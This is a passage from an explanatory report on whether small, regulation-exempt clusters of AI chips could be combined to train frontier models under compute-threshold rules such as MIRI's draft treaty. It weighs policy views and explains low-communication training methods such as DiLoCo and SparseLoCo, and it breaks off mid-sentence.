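# Adding Up Exempt AI Chips: Can Many Small Holdings Train a Frontier Model?

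## What the exemptions cover and how training compute is counted

Compute limits restrict AI development through the hardware it needs. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and officials can find and count chips more easily than ideas or software. Governments and researchers have so far proposed registering the chips, monitoring what large groups of them do, or capping the computation used to train a model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, the first compute threshold to take effect was in an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked.

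Most of these schemes exempt small holdings. The owner of a gaming card, a university server or a cluster below a stated size does not have to register it or accept inspections, because hardware on that scale could not train a dangerous model in a reasonable time. This reasoning is sound as long as the holdings stay separate. But if one owner with many sites, or many owners acting together, can combine exempt hardware in a single training run, the exemption may allow the models that the limit is meant to prevent.

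### Operations, speed, memory and connections

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s is the number of these operations that hardware performs per second. Even a slow chip can reach any total if it runs long enough.

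A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. When developers don't publish these numbers, outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of such estimates, used the parameter count and dataset size to estimate compute for the Chinese model Doubao-pro. It labels that estimate "high-precision" and its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, "speculative".

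Analysts usually measure a chip's speed against NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. They convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", but the conversion is rough. Epoch AI tells users of its dataset to treat the number as a "sense" of scale more than a measurement. Training also never reaches the rated speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Engineers call the share of the rated speed that chips achieve utilisation.

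Besides speed, a chip needs enough accelerator memory, the fast memory attached directly to it, because it works efficiently only on numbers stored there. During training, this memory holds the model's parameters, the pending correction to each one and a running record of earlier corrections, which together take roughly 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up. The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1.1 terabytes. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, so the model would have to be spread over at least 14 of them, even before counting the memory needed to process text. Accelerator memory is also expensive, often making up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*).

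Chips that share a model have to exchange numbers constantly, so connection speed matters too. *Cluster Technical Requirements*, a hardware specification from the computing provider SF Compute, calls for machines with eight H100s each and network cards that carry 400 gigabits a second. Copying the 70-billion-parameter model, about 140 gigabytes, from one machine to another takes about three seconds at that speed and almost 19 minutes over a home connection of one gigabit a second.

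That gap is the main reason large training runs have normally taken place in one building. Kryś and colleagues describe a method called data parallelism, in which developers train several copies of the model at once. Each copy, or replica, works through its own share of the text, and the replicas then merge their results so that they all start again from the same parameters. In the ordinary version, they merge after every step, and a step lasts seconds. With a 19-minute transfer between steps, the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

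Electricity demand, by contrast, is a reason to spread training across sites. The same paper put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 well above 100 megawatts (about what 80,000 households use), with projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to a single site, and some large developers had already begun to train one model across several of their own data centres.

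### How large the frontier is

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question on whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027, listed Grok 4 as the largest model when it opened in September 2025. Epoch's summary still listed it as the largest in July 2026.

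Secrecy is a likelier explanation for this than a halt in growth. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, the largest run of late 2026 uses several times as much compute as Grok 4's. Informal guesses for the biggest models of 2026 start at around 10²⁷ FLOP, though nobody outside the companies can confirm them. The published figure is best read as a dated lower bound on the largest training run.

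Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP are also becoming common. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed that threshold, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

### What a rule can count

A limit has to apply to something officials can count, and the options are a chip, a cluster, a training run or an owner.

Export controls have often limited the performance of individual chips. NVIDIA, for example, designed its H20 to stay within the American limits on chips for China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, points out that the performance of each chip has limited strategic relevance where buyers can network chips in similar configurations, because they can link more of them to reach the total performance they want.

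Counting clusters deals with that problem inside a building, but it then matters what makes a group of chips one cluster. Epoch AI's database defines a cluster as standing on one continuous campus, without significant physical separation. That definition works well for a list of data centres, but a law that used it would count two halves of one network, at opposite ends of a city, as two clusters.

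A limit on the size of each exempt cluster doesn't limit how many chips a firm can hold in total. Suppose a rule exempts every cluster of up to 16 chips and defines a cluster by its location. A firm with 17 chips in one room would have to register, but a firm with 16 chips in each of ten towns could hold 160 without registering any. If the limit were halved to 8, the second firm would need twenty locations to hold the same number. Limiting how powerful each chip can be doesn't cap the total either, since a firm can buy as many permitted chips as it can pay for.

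A limit on the training run counts the ten towns' operations together if they work on one model, wherever the machines are. But a run can't be seen from outside. Officials learn of it only if the developer declares it or they monitor the hardware, and they don't monitor exempt hardware. Researchers call deliberate use of this gap "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to stay under a reporting limit. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a developer who divides a run into smaller workloads and places them with different cloud companies.

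Counting by owner would catch the firm with ten rooms but miss ten firms with one room each, or several thousand volunteers. It also requires deciding whether a rented chip counts as the cloud company's or the developer's, since developers rent many of their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes separate datasets for chips sold, the companies that own them and the companies that use them.

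### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has proposed specific numbers for an exemption of this kind. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. No state has adopted the treaty. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not exist, and they call their numerical thresholds guesses that need further study.

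The draft limits both training runs and clusters. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could train below 10²² FLOP without permission. The draft would separately ban post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP, because the weights of many large models are already public and nobody can recall them.

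These thresholds are far below the frontier. The ban begins at a five-hundredth of the Grok 4 estimate, so it also covers some much smaller models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, and puts the cost of a run at the limit at around a million dollars. Whether exempt chips can be combined to train a frontier model is therefore a separate question from whether they can be combined to break the treaty. A pool of hardware that could never produce another Grok 4 might still break this treaty many times over, and people who disagree about exemptions are sometimes just assuming different totals.

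MIRI argues for such a low limit on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. Its staff would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late, whereas they can calculate compute beforehand. MIRI accepts that compute tracks capability only roughly, because better data and algorithms can produce a more capable system with the same number of operations.

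To make the limits on training enforceable, the draft requires every "covered chip cluster" to stand in a declared and monitored facility. A covered cluster is a set of chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. In the original text, chips belong to the same networked cluster if any of these conditions holds:

- they are in the same place;
- the connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second;
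- they are networked to perform work together.

Capacity is measured by speed. Scher and colleagues judged that memory also matters for training, but less than speed does. A later version of the draft adds a memory threshold. They chose 25 gigabits a second because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

Under this definition, the firm with ten rooms would not be exempt. Its rooms are in different towns, connected by ordinary internet lines that would stay under 25 gigabits a second. But once the rooms train one model, they are working together and count as a cluster of 160. The draft's wording therefore covers aggregation, but detecting it is harder. Whether chips are working together depends on how they are used, and inspectors do not routinely check the use of exempt chips. Instead, governments would make "reasonable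 efforts" to monitor chip sales and spot newly formed clusters, and whistleblowers who report them would have legal protection. The draft would not require every loose chip to be registered.

### Why the limit is 16

Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough to exempt private individuals and low enough to prevent prohibited training. The limit of 16 H100s would have cost about $500,000 to reach in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many. A few old games consoles would fall far below it. Larger research groups would not be exempt. The Kempner Institute at Harvard has reported 384 H100s among its chips, 24 times the limit, though its director says very few academic institutions offer computing on that scale.

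A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. According to the paper, clusters of 10,000 chips should be fairly easy to find and clusters below 100 quite difficult. The paper would allow the limit to be lowered to 8 if experience calls for it. MIRI concedes that even a cluster of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably.

The remaining argument is about time. The authors assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a utilisation of 50 per cent, which they call realistic but optimistic. The sum is then short:

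- 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s
- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

In about a week, one exempt cluster can reach the level of training compute at which monitoring should begin, which MIRI accepts. Reaching the banned level would take two years, which MIRI calls unprecedentedly long and possibly long enough for someone to notice. Both times would double with 16-bit arithmetic.

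All of this holds for one cluster. The same division for ten clusters and for a thousand, on the unrealistic assumption that separate sites work together as well as one machine room, gives these times:

| Training compute | 1 cluster (16 H100s) | 10 clusters (160) | 1,000 clusters (16,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 7.3 days | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days | 7.3 days | 1.8 hours |
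| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) | 2 years | 73 days | 18 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4 estimate) | 1,000 years | 100 years | 1 year |

Ten clusters, with chips worth about $5 million at the 2025 price, would cut the time from two years to ten weeks. A run the size of Grok 4's would take a year even with a thousand clusters, worth about $500 million. These are the shortest possible times at that utilisation, and slow connections between the sites would lengthen the times in the last two columns.

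The post-training row points to a different problem for the draft, because a single exempt cluster could exceed the prohibited threshold in about ten weeks without being linked to any others. In practice, the cluster's memory would rule out the largest models, and post-training often uses chips less efficiently than the 50 per cent assumed here. Still, the argument that 16 chips are too slow to do anything prohibited is much stronger for training a new model than for improving an existing one.

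If research into better algorithms continued, 16 H100-equivalents could train increasingly capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a regulator who wanted to hold capability constant would have to cut the exemption from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two within two years, and after that the limit would start to reach consumer hardware. They do not want governments to monitor home computers, which is one reason they pair the limits on chips with a ban on research into better algorithms.

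## Four views on whether exempt hardware can be added up

In theory, a thousand exempt clusters could match Grok 4's training run in about a year. People who write about compute limits draw four conclusions from calculations like this. Some think exemptions will make any threshold ineffective. Others think scattered hardware could train a large model, but that nobody will gather enough of it. MIRI's researchers would keep the exemption and support it with other rules, while some readers of their draft think the exemption is already too small.

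### Compute thresholds will fail

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, made the case against thresholds in the autumn of 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. The part of his argument that concerns exemptions has three premises:

1. A rule that applies above a certain amount of compute has to state the amount.
2. A developer who wants to avoid the rule can split a training run so that no single data centre handles that much.
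3. The methods for splitting runs will improve, because nearly every developer wants them to.

If all three are true, a threshold binds only the developers who are willing to obey it.

Ball's example is a rule that would make data centres check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power. The US Commerce Department had proposed such a rule, as had SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models, which the governor had just vetoed. Checking every customer would be a huge burden, so both proposals exempted smaller customers. Ball expected the final threshold to be an amount of compute, and wrote that publishing it would give anyone who wanted to avoid the checks "precise instructions for how to do so".

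His third premise is that almost the whole field has a motive to solve the problem, which usually leads to progress. Large companies want to pool their data centres and get around local shortages of electricity. Start-ups and universities would like to share the few chips they have, and Chinese developers have to make the most of limited supplies under American export controls. Ball didn't claim to know how far the progress would go. He listed several uncertainties in 2024, including whether one run could span data centres with different owners and whether it could mix different types of chip. He thought it unlikely that AI training would go as far as a network like Folding@home, in which volunteers lent the spare capacity of their own computers to simulate proteins.

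Some of Ball's objections would hold even if nobody split a training run. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms. If lawmakers raise it to spare those firms, they miss capable models, because developers also learn to do more with the same compute. By his account, models with only 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. Ball accepts thresholds as a temporary way to make the few largest developers talk to the government. He expects lasting thresholds to drive development out of sight, like the "War on Drugs".

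Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, goes further, arguing that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's networked computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of methods for enforcing limits, treats this as the strongest sceptical position in the literature. It also warns that large runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. But Mueller's argument is too broad as an objection to MIRI's draft, which leaves nearly all ordinary computers alone. His objection would apply in full only if those computers could do the same job as AI chips.

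The companies that build decentralised networks say they can, and they are pleased about it. Alexander Long founded Pluralis, a start-up that trains models over the internet. His stated aim is a publicly owned competitor to the "emerging oligopoly" of companies that make the largest models. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, answered four common objections:

- **Home connections are too slow.** Engineers designed the standard methods for data centres, so those methods naturally fail elsewhere. Researchers had already trained a small model over ordinary connections with altered ones.
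- **Consumer devices are too small.** Most single layers of a large model fit on a gaming card, and software can divide a layer further.
- **It will always cost more.** Scattered machines need no cooling plant and can run where electricity is cheap. In any case, customers go to the best model, so an expensive method succeeds if it produces a better one.
- **The network will never be big enough.** Volunteers alone would not suffice, but people join in far greater numbers when a network pays them.

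The argument depends most on the last answer. Long's evidence is Bitcoin, whose miners earn money for the computing they do. They used about 17 gigawatts of electricity on average in 2022, while he estimated that the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use about 0.24 gigawatts. The comparison is good evidence that payment can bring together an enormous amount of hardware, but it doesn't show that hardware suitable for training exists in such quantities. Most Bitcoin machines can do only one kind of calculation and would be useless for training.

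Jake Brukhman, whose investment firm CoinFund has backed Pluralis, argued for decentralised training in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (July 2026). He says critics first called it impossible, then too expensive, then suitable only for small models, and were wrong each time. By then, a network of independently owned computers had trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Brukhman also thinks such networks could sustain open models, which anyone may copy. He expects companies to stop releasing these models because they cost a great deal to build and earn little, whereas a network could pay the people who contribute computing power.

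Brukhman's political argument matters most for anyone designing a limit. "A data center can be outspent, sanctioned, or seized," he writes, and he thinks a network of millions of devices cannot. A regulator would call that a loophole, but Brukhman sees it as protection against a few companies and governments controlling the technology.

Brukhman is less convincing on timing. He cites Epoch AI for the finding that decentralised training is growing about four times as fast as conventional training, and concludes that the only open question is when the gap will close. Jaime Sevilla's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives matching growth rates but concludes that the gap probably won't close this decade.

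### Possible, but nobody will gather enough hardware

Sevilla agrees with the builders about the technique. After looking at more than 100 papers with his colleagues, he was optimistic that slow connections would not limit decentralised training any time soon. Developers have several ways to reduce the data that sites exchange. Many remain untested at scale or in combination, and he doesn't expect all to work, but he thinks there are enough to choose from. He also expects engineers to cope with unreliable machines and with contributors who don't trust each other.

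Sevilla doubts that anyone would supply enough chips. The richest developers can afford data centres that use chips more efficiently, so they have no reason to train over the internet. That leaves small companies and volunteers, whose largest runs by the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. Their runs would have to grow more than a thousandfold to catch up, because the frontier is growing too. Sevilla concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough compute for a frontier model this decade.

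Sevilla's forecast is sound for a world in which rich developers may build what they like. It is less useful for judging a strict limit, which would change their incentives. If governments banned large training runs, a wealthy developer might have a reason to buy scattered hardware it would not bother with today. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the extra cost is unattractive now, but developers may be willing to pay it once regulation stands in their way. Sevilla was forecasting the growth of open projects that ask people to join, not secret projects with large budgets.

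The reassurance also depends on which limit a regulator is trying to enforce. A thousandth of the Grok 4 estimate is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is half the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training and 50 times the level at which monitoring would begin. Projects of this size don't threaten a limit at the frontier, but they already matter to a limit like MIRI's. Sevilla concedes at the end of his article that decentralised projects limit the scale of model that regulation can affect if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres. Ball had argued something close to this a year earlier.

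A second argument for staying calm is about ownership. In Lynette Bye's 2025 article for Transformer, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told her that fears about decentralised training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even when each company's sites are counted together. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies already record how much their customers use, and they could share those records to detect a customer splitting a run among several of them. A developer who tried to build a secret network would need sites too big to hide, and laying cables between them would require construction that is easy to spot.

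This argument is strong against a technology giant that spreads its chips over more buildings, because the number of owners stays the same. It is much weaker against small exempt holdings, because 16 chips don't need a large building and the cables matter only if training cannot work over ordinary connections. On that question, Transformer relied on Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, who called frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

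By December 2025 Sevilla, at the same institute, had concluded that slow connections were not the main obstacle. Both thought a frontier model was unlikely to be trained on home computers, Erdil because of slow internet connections and Sevilla because of the supply of chips. If Sevilla is right, the argument about connections is much weaker, but the argument about who owns the chips still holds. The article's "yet" refers to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This kind of training is easier to spread out because the chips need to exchange updates less often, but Erdil warned that researchers did not yet understand it well.

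### The exemption can stay if other rules support it

MIRI's researchers accept that small clusters could work together but still want to exempt them. They argue that an exemption is safe if few chips are left to combine under it and there are many chances to catch anyone who tries.

The draft treaty would give each state 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility. States could not split a large cluster into small ones to avoid this duty. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they were as long as nobody combined them into a larger cluster, moved them between sites to defeat monitoring, or used them for banned training. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. After such a count, Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for.

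Robi Rahman of MIRI explains in the institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the draft's ban on joining exempt clusters is hard to enforce. A developer could collect thousands of chips in groups below the limit, he writes, and if inspectors found one group, deny that it belonged to anything larger. He estimated from a simulation that clusters small enough to escape every proposed monitoring rule could together exceed all of those rules' compute limits. He and Ball agree up to this point.

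Ball takes the problem as a reason not to build lasting rules on compute thresholds, while Rahman wants to add other rules to them. Scattered hardware wastes some of its capacity, so a secret network needs more chips than an ordinary data centre would for the same model, and officials may notice that chips are missing from the count. The network also needs many sites, and an inspector may trace one site's connections to the others. The technicians who visit those sites may report the operation in return for protection and a reward. Rahman would also limit the memory of exempt clusters, which would force the developer to use more sites. He thinks these measures together make it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret.

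This is plausible for the tens of thousands of sites Rahman has in mind, since it is hard to believe that everyone who serviced them would keep quiet. A smaller violation would be easier to hide. On the ideal figures given earlier, ten exempt clusters could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks, and a handful of trusted people could look after them. The argument also depends on the rest of the treaty, because without an initial count nobody would notice that chips were missing. A country that copied the 16-chip exemption into its own law, but left out the count and the inspections, would get little protection from it.

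Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that policy discussions often confuse: one organisation training a model across many sites, and a community training one with nobody in overall control. MIRI's measures suit the single organisation because it buys chips in bulk, has employees who know what it is doing, and can be punished by a court. In a fully decentralised network, anyone can contribute without permission, the machines check each other's work, and training continues when some of them drop out. Nobody could order the network to stop, which people in the field call the "no off-switch" problem. No network had reached this stage when the paper appeared in 2025, though several companies were aiming for it.

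A community network, however, would have trouble staying secret because it has to recruit strangers. Officials would probably know about it but struggle to stop it. A single organisation would give them someone to stop, but they might never learn of its training run. Whistleblowers and inspections help find a hidden run but do much less to stop a public one.

Kryś and colleagues write that governments may not need to intervene in such runs if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society gets better at defending itself against misuse. They also think that cheap, collectively owned models could help prevent a concentration of power. This puts them closer to Brukhman than to MIRI. Their forecast is close to Sevilla's, in that they expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any good method that the decentralised projects invent.

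### The exemption is already too strict

When MIRI announced its draft online, one commenter said that a limit of 16 H100s seemed too low. He took the largest known training run and worked out how long one exempt cluster would need to match it, counting an H100 as 10¹⁵ operations a second and assuming that the chips achieved half their rated speed:

- 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,981 years

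He reasoned that a treaty should allow models somewhat weaker than today's best, because the largest runs so far have not caused a catastrophe. The treaty only has to keep small clusters from reaching the frontier for as long as it lasts, and no treaty will last the 1,981 years they would need. He then allowed for better algorithms cutting the compute needed to a tenth, which reduces the time to about 198 years. If 50 years were long enough, the limit could be four times as high, at 64 H100s.

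The authors replied that most of the disagreement came from using different targets. The commenter wanted to prevent another Grok 4, while their draft caps training at a five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute. They also suggested using the H100's faster 8-bit speed in the calculation, which halves every training time. Together, these changes reduce the 1,981 years to about two. A cluster of 64 H100s, the size he proposed, would reach the draft's limit in six months. His real objection is therefore to the limit on training.

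His allowance for better algorithms is also less cautious than it looks. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year, which would make algorithms ten times as efficient in a little over two years. The allowance would last 50 years only if the treaty's ban on research into better algorithms worked almost perfectly.

The calculation covers a single cluster working alone, which neither side of the exchange mentioned. Under the commenter's assumptions, a cluster of 64 H100s needs about 50 years to match today's frontier, but 25 such clusters working together without losses would need two years. Under the existing limit of 16 H100s, finishing in two years would take 100 clusters. Either network would contain 1,600 H100s, worth about $50 million at the 2025 price. Raising the limit to 64 would therefore reduce the number of sites a secret developer had to hide from 100 to 25, although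 the developer would still have to buy the same amount of hardware.

The commenter has a better case where the law sets a higher threshold. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California regulates those who use more than 10²⁶, as Rahman notes. One exempt cluster would need about 20 years to reach the European threshold and 200 to reach the Californian one, by the same arithmetic that gives two years for MIRI's limit. If a regulator could be sure that clusters would stay separate, it could exempt much larger ones and spare most university laboratories. The tight limit on cluster size is mainly useful where the threshold is very low or where clusters might be joined.

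### Where the views part

The researchers reach different conclusions but agree on a fair amount. Ball and Rahman both think that developers could split a run to avoid a published threshold. Ball and Sevilla both doubt that millions of home computers will train a frontier model, and both accept that scattered training limits what regulation can reach. The researchers also know each other's work. Sevilla thanks Scher for comments on his article, and Rahman thanks both Sevilla and Scher for help with his research. The camps still disagree on four questions.

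The views differ on how much efficiency is lost when clusters work together. With an efficiency factor of 0.5, ten clusters do the work of five. At 0.1, they do the work of one, and the exemption would need no further protection. Long and Sevilla expect tolerable losses, while Erdil thought the slow internet would make the attempt nearly hopeless. The 1,981-year calculation counts only one cluster's work.

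The views differ on how much hardware is available. The builders count every laptop and phone that might join. Sevilla asks how many chips a project could realistically attract, and Scher and colleagues consider only the chips left after governments have collected the large clusters. The evidence on consumer hardware is especially weak. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify international agreements, excludes consumer graphics cards from its analysis and leaves their possible use in violations to later research. Kryś and colleagues called for a proper estimate of how much computing power consumer cards and small clusters could contribute.

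**Would anyone notice?** To detect developers who combine exempt chips, Heim and Pilz rely on the small number of large buyers, while Rahman relies on missing chips, informers and inspections. Ball fears that strict rules would teach developers to hide. Brukhman's networks recruit in public, so they would be easy to find, but it is less clear what a government could do about them.

**The burden of a tighter rule.** A lower limit brings more people under inspection. The commenter thought a limit of 16 chips was already too restrictive, while Scher and colleagues would go down to 8 if they had to. Better engineering data cannot settle where to set the limit, because that depends on how dangerous a model above the threshold would be. Someone who thinks such a model could lead to human extinction will accept inspections of university laboratories that someone who sees no great danger in today's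 models probably wouldn't.

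## How a model is trained across slow connections

In ordinary data parallelism, the replicas average their gradients after every step. A gradient is a list with one small correction for every parameter, so at each step every node has to send and receive a list with as many entries as the model has parameters.

Sevilla of Epoch AI worked out how long this would take over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. His example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes roughly 235,000 updates. With 32 bits for each correction, and a factor of two for sending and receiving, the sum is:

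- 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits a second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days per update
- 235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The computing itself would take additional time. Engineers can do little to speed up other people's internet connections, so they have looked for ways to exchange corrections less often and to send fewer bits each time.

### Exchanging less often

The oldest remedy is local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic procedure of training in small corrective steps). Each replica takes several steps alone before averaging its parameters with the others. Averaging every 20 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic to a twentieth. Researchers rarely used more than 20 local steps until *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used 500.

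DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", has an inner loop that runs on each replica and an outer loop that joins them. Write θ for the shared parameters at the start of a round, θᵢ for replica i's own copy and H for the number of local steps. One round then goes as follows:

1. Every replica copies the shared parameters: θᵢ ← θ.
2. It trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text: θᵢ ← AdamW(θᵢ, gradient).
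3. The replicas average the distances they have moved: Δ = average of (θ − θᵢ).
4. They update a running record of earlier rounds: m ← βm + Δ.
5. They move the shared parameters: θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm).

AdamW is the usual rule for turning gradients into corrections. It keeps its own record for every parameter, but the replicas never exchange those records, so the traffic in each round is still one number per parameter. The outer record m is called momentum. β sets how much of the past movement carries over, and α sets how far the shared parameters move.

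Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00 and four replicas finish with it at 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92, an average drop of 0.09. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.9, the first outer step lowers the shared value by about 0.086. If the replicas lower it by the same average amount in the next round, the step grows to 0.122, because momentum carries over part of the first round's change. If they raised it instead, the two rounds would partly cancel out. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain averaging, without momentum, and it did poorly.

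"DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models" tested the method with eight workers, each training one replica. When the workers synchronized every 500 steps, the result was slightly better than ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing. But the largest model had 400 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size, and most of the tests started from a model that had already gone through 24,000 steps of ordinary training.

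Researchers have since changed several parts of DiLoCo. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) describes two variants: MuLoCo, which replaces AdamW with a newer rule called Muon, and IsoLoCo, which evens out the combined update before the outer step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested them together with 8 to 128 replicas and found that their benefits add up. That range matters for exempt hardware because DiLoCo works less well as the number of replicas grows, and combining many small clusters would mean using many replicas. Another variant, *AutoLoCo* (2026), varies the number of local steps during training instead of fixing it in advance.

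### Spreading the exchange over time

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the size of each exchange. After 500 steps without communication, the whole model has to be sent over the connection at once, and the chips sit idle until the transfer finishes. On Sevilla's home connection, the replicas of DeepSeek-V3 would still stop for eight days at each exchange.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanges them in turn. With two fragments and 100 local steps, the first fragment goes out at steps 100 and 200, and the second at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still gets 100 local steps between exchanges, but the connection carries only half the model at a time.

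The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged version arrives a few steps later, each replica merges it with its own version, which has changed in the meantime. Each replica can merge them by taking the midpoint of the two.

Working in fragments also saves accelerator memory. Ordinary DiLoCo needs about two-thirds more memory than data parallelism, because each replica stores the shared parameters and the momentum as well as its own working copy. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in the computer's ordinary memory and load one fragment at a time. For a model with 100 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues put the extra accelerator memory at 2 per cent.

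In a simulation, ordinary data parallelism needed connections of 100 to 300 gigabits a second, depending on the size of the model, to keep chips computing 95 per cent of the time. Streaming DiLoCo, with compressed messages, needed between 1 and 5 gigabits a second. That is well below the 25 gigabits a second in MIRI's definition of a cluster, so the draft would cover such a network only because the machines work together.

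Home connections are much slower. Even 1 gigabit a second is about 17 times Sevilla's figure for them. Training during the exchange also helps less on a slow connection. Streaming DiLoCo recommends waiting at most five steps for a fragment, because quality suffers after that, and a home connection may take far longer to deliver one. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reimplemented this overlap of training and exchange and found that it saved almost no time at the low speeds the paper considered. With the overlap but without fragments, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters broke down within about 900 steps.

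### Sending smaller messages

The simplest way to shrink a message is to round the numbers in it. Streaming DiLoCo sends each correction in 4 bits instead of 32, with one bit for the sign and three for the rough size. The receiving machine adds the corrections at full precision, so rounding errors don't build up in the sum.

A replica can also leave most of the corrections out. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced a method called SparseLoCo that sends only the largest ones. It keeps the unsent remainder and adds it to the next round's corrections, a technique known as error feedback. With e for the remainder, each replica does the following after its local steps:

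1. It adds the new changes to what was left over: e ← βe + Δ.
2. It selects the largest values in e, rounds them to 2 bits and sends them.
3. It subtracts what it has sent from e and keeps the rest.

Suppose a parameter changes by 0.01 in every round, and only values above 0.05 are large enough to send. With β at 0.95, the remainder grows to 0.0195 after two rounds and 0.045 after five. In the sixth round it reaches 0.053, and the replica sends it. The replica therefore eventually sends small changes that persist, while changes that keep reversing cancel out before they are sent.

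Adding this selection to DiLoCo made the models much worse. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that DiLoCo's shared momentum kept repeating the few large changes that were sent. They removed the momentum because the stored remainder already carries information from earlier rounds, much as the momentum did. In their main test, with a model of 512 million parameters, each update took 17 megabytes, compared with 512 megabytes for DiLoCo. Rounding to 2 bits did not measurably harm the model, but rounding to 1 bit ruined it.

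The largest model trained this way is the 72-billion-parameter one that Brukhman cited. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that they compressed its updates more than 146 times. The ratio depends on what one compares the message with. Their software divides the corrections into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 from each block. Every correction takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block:

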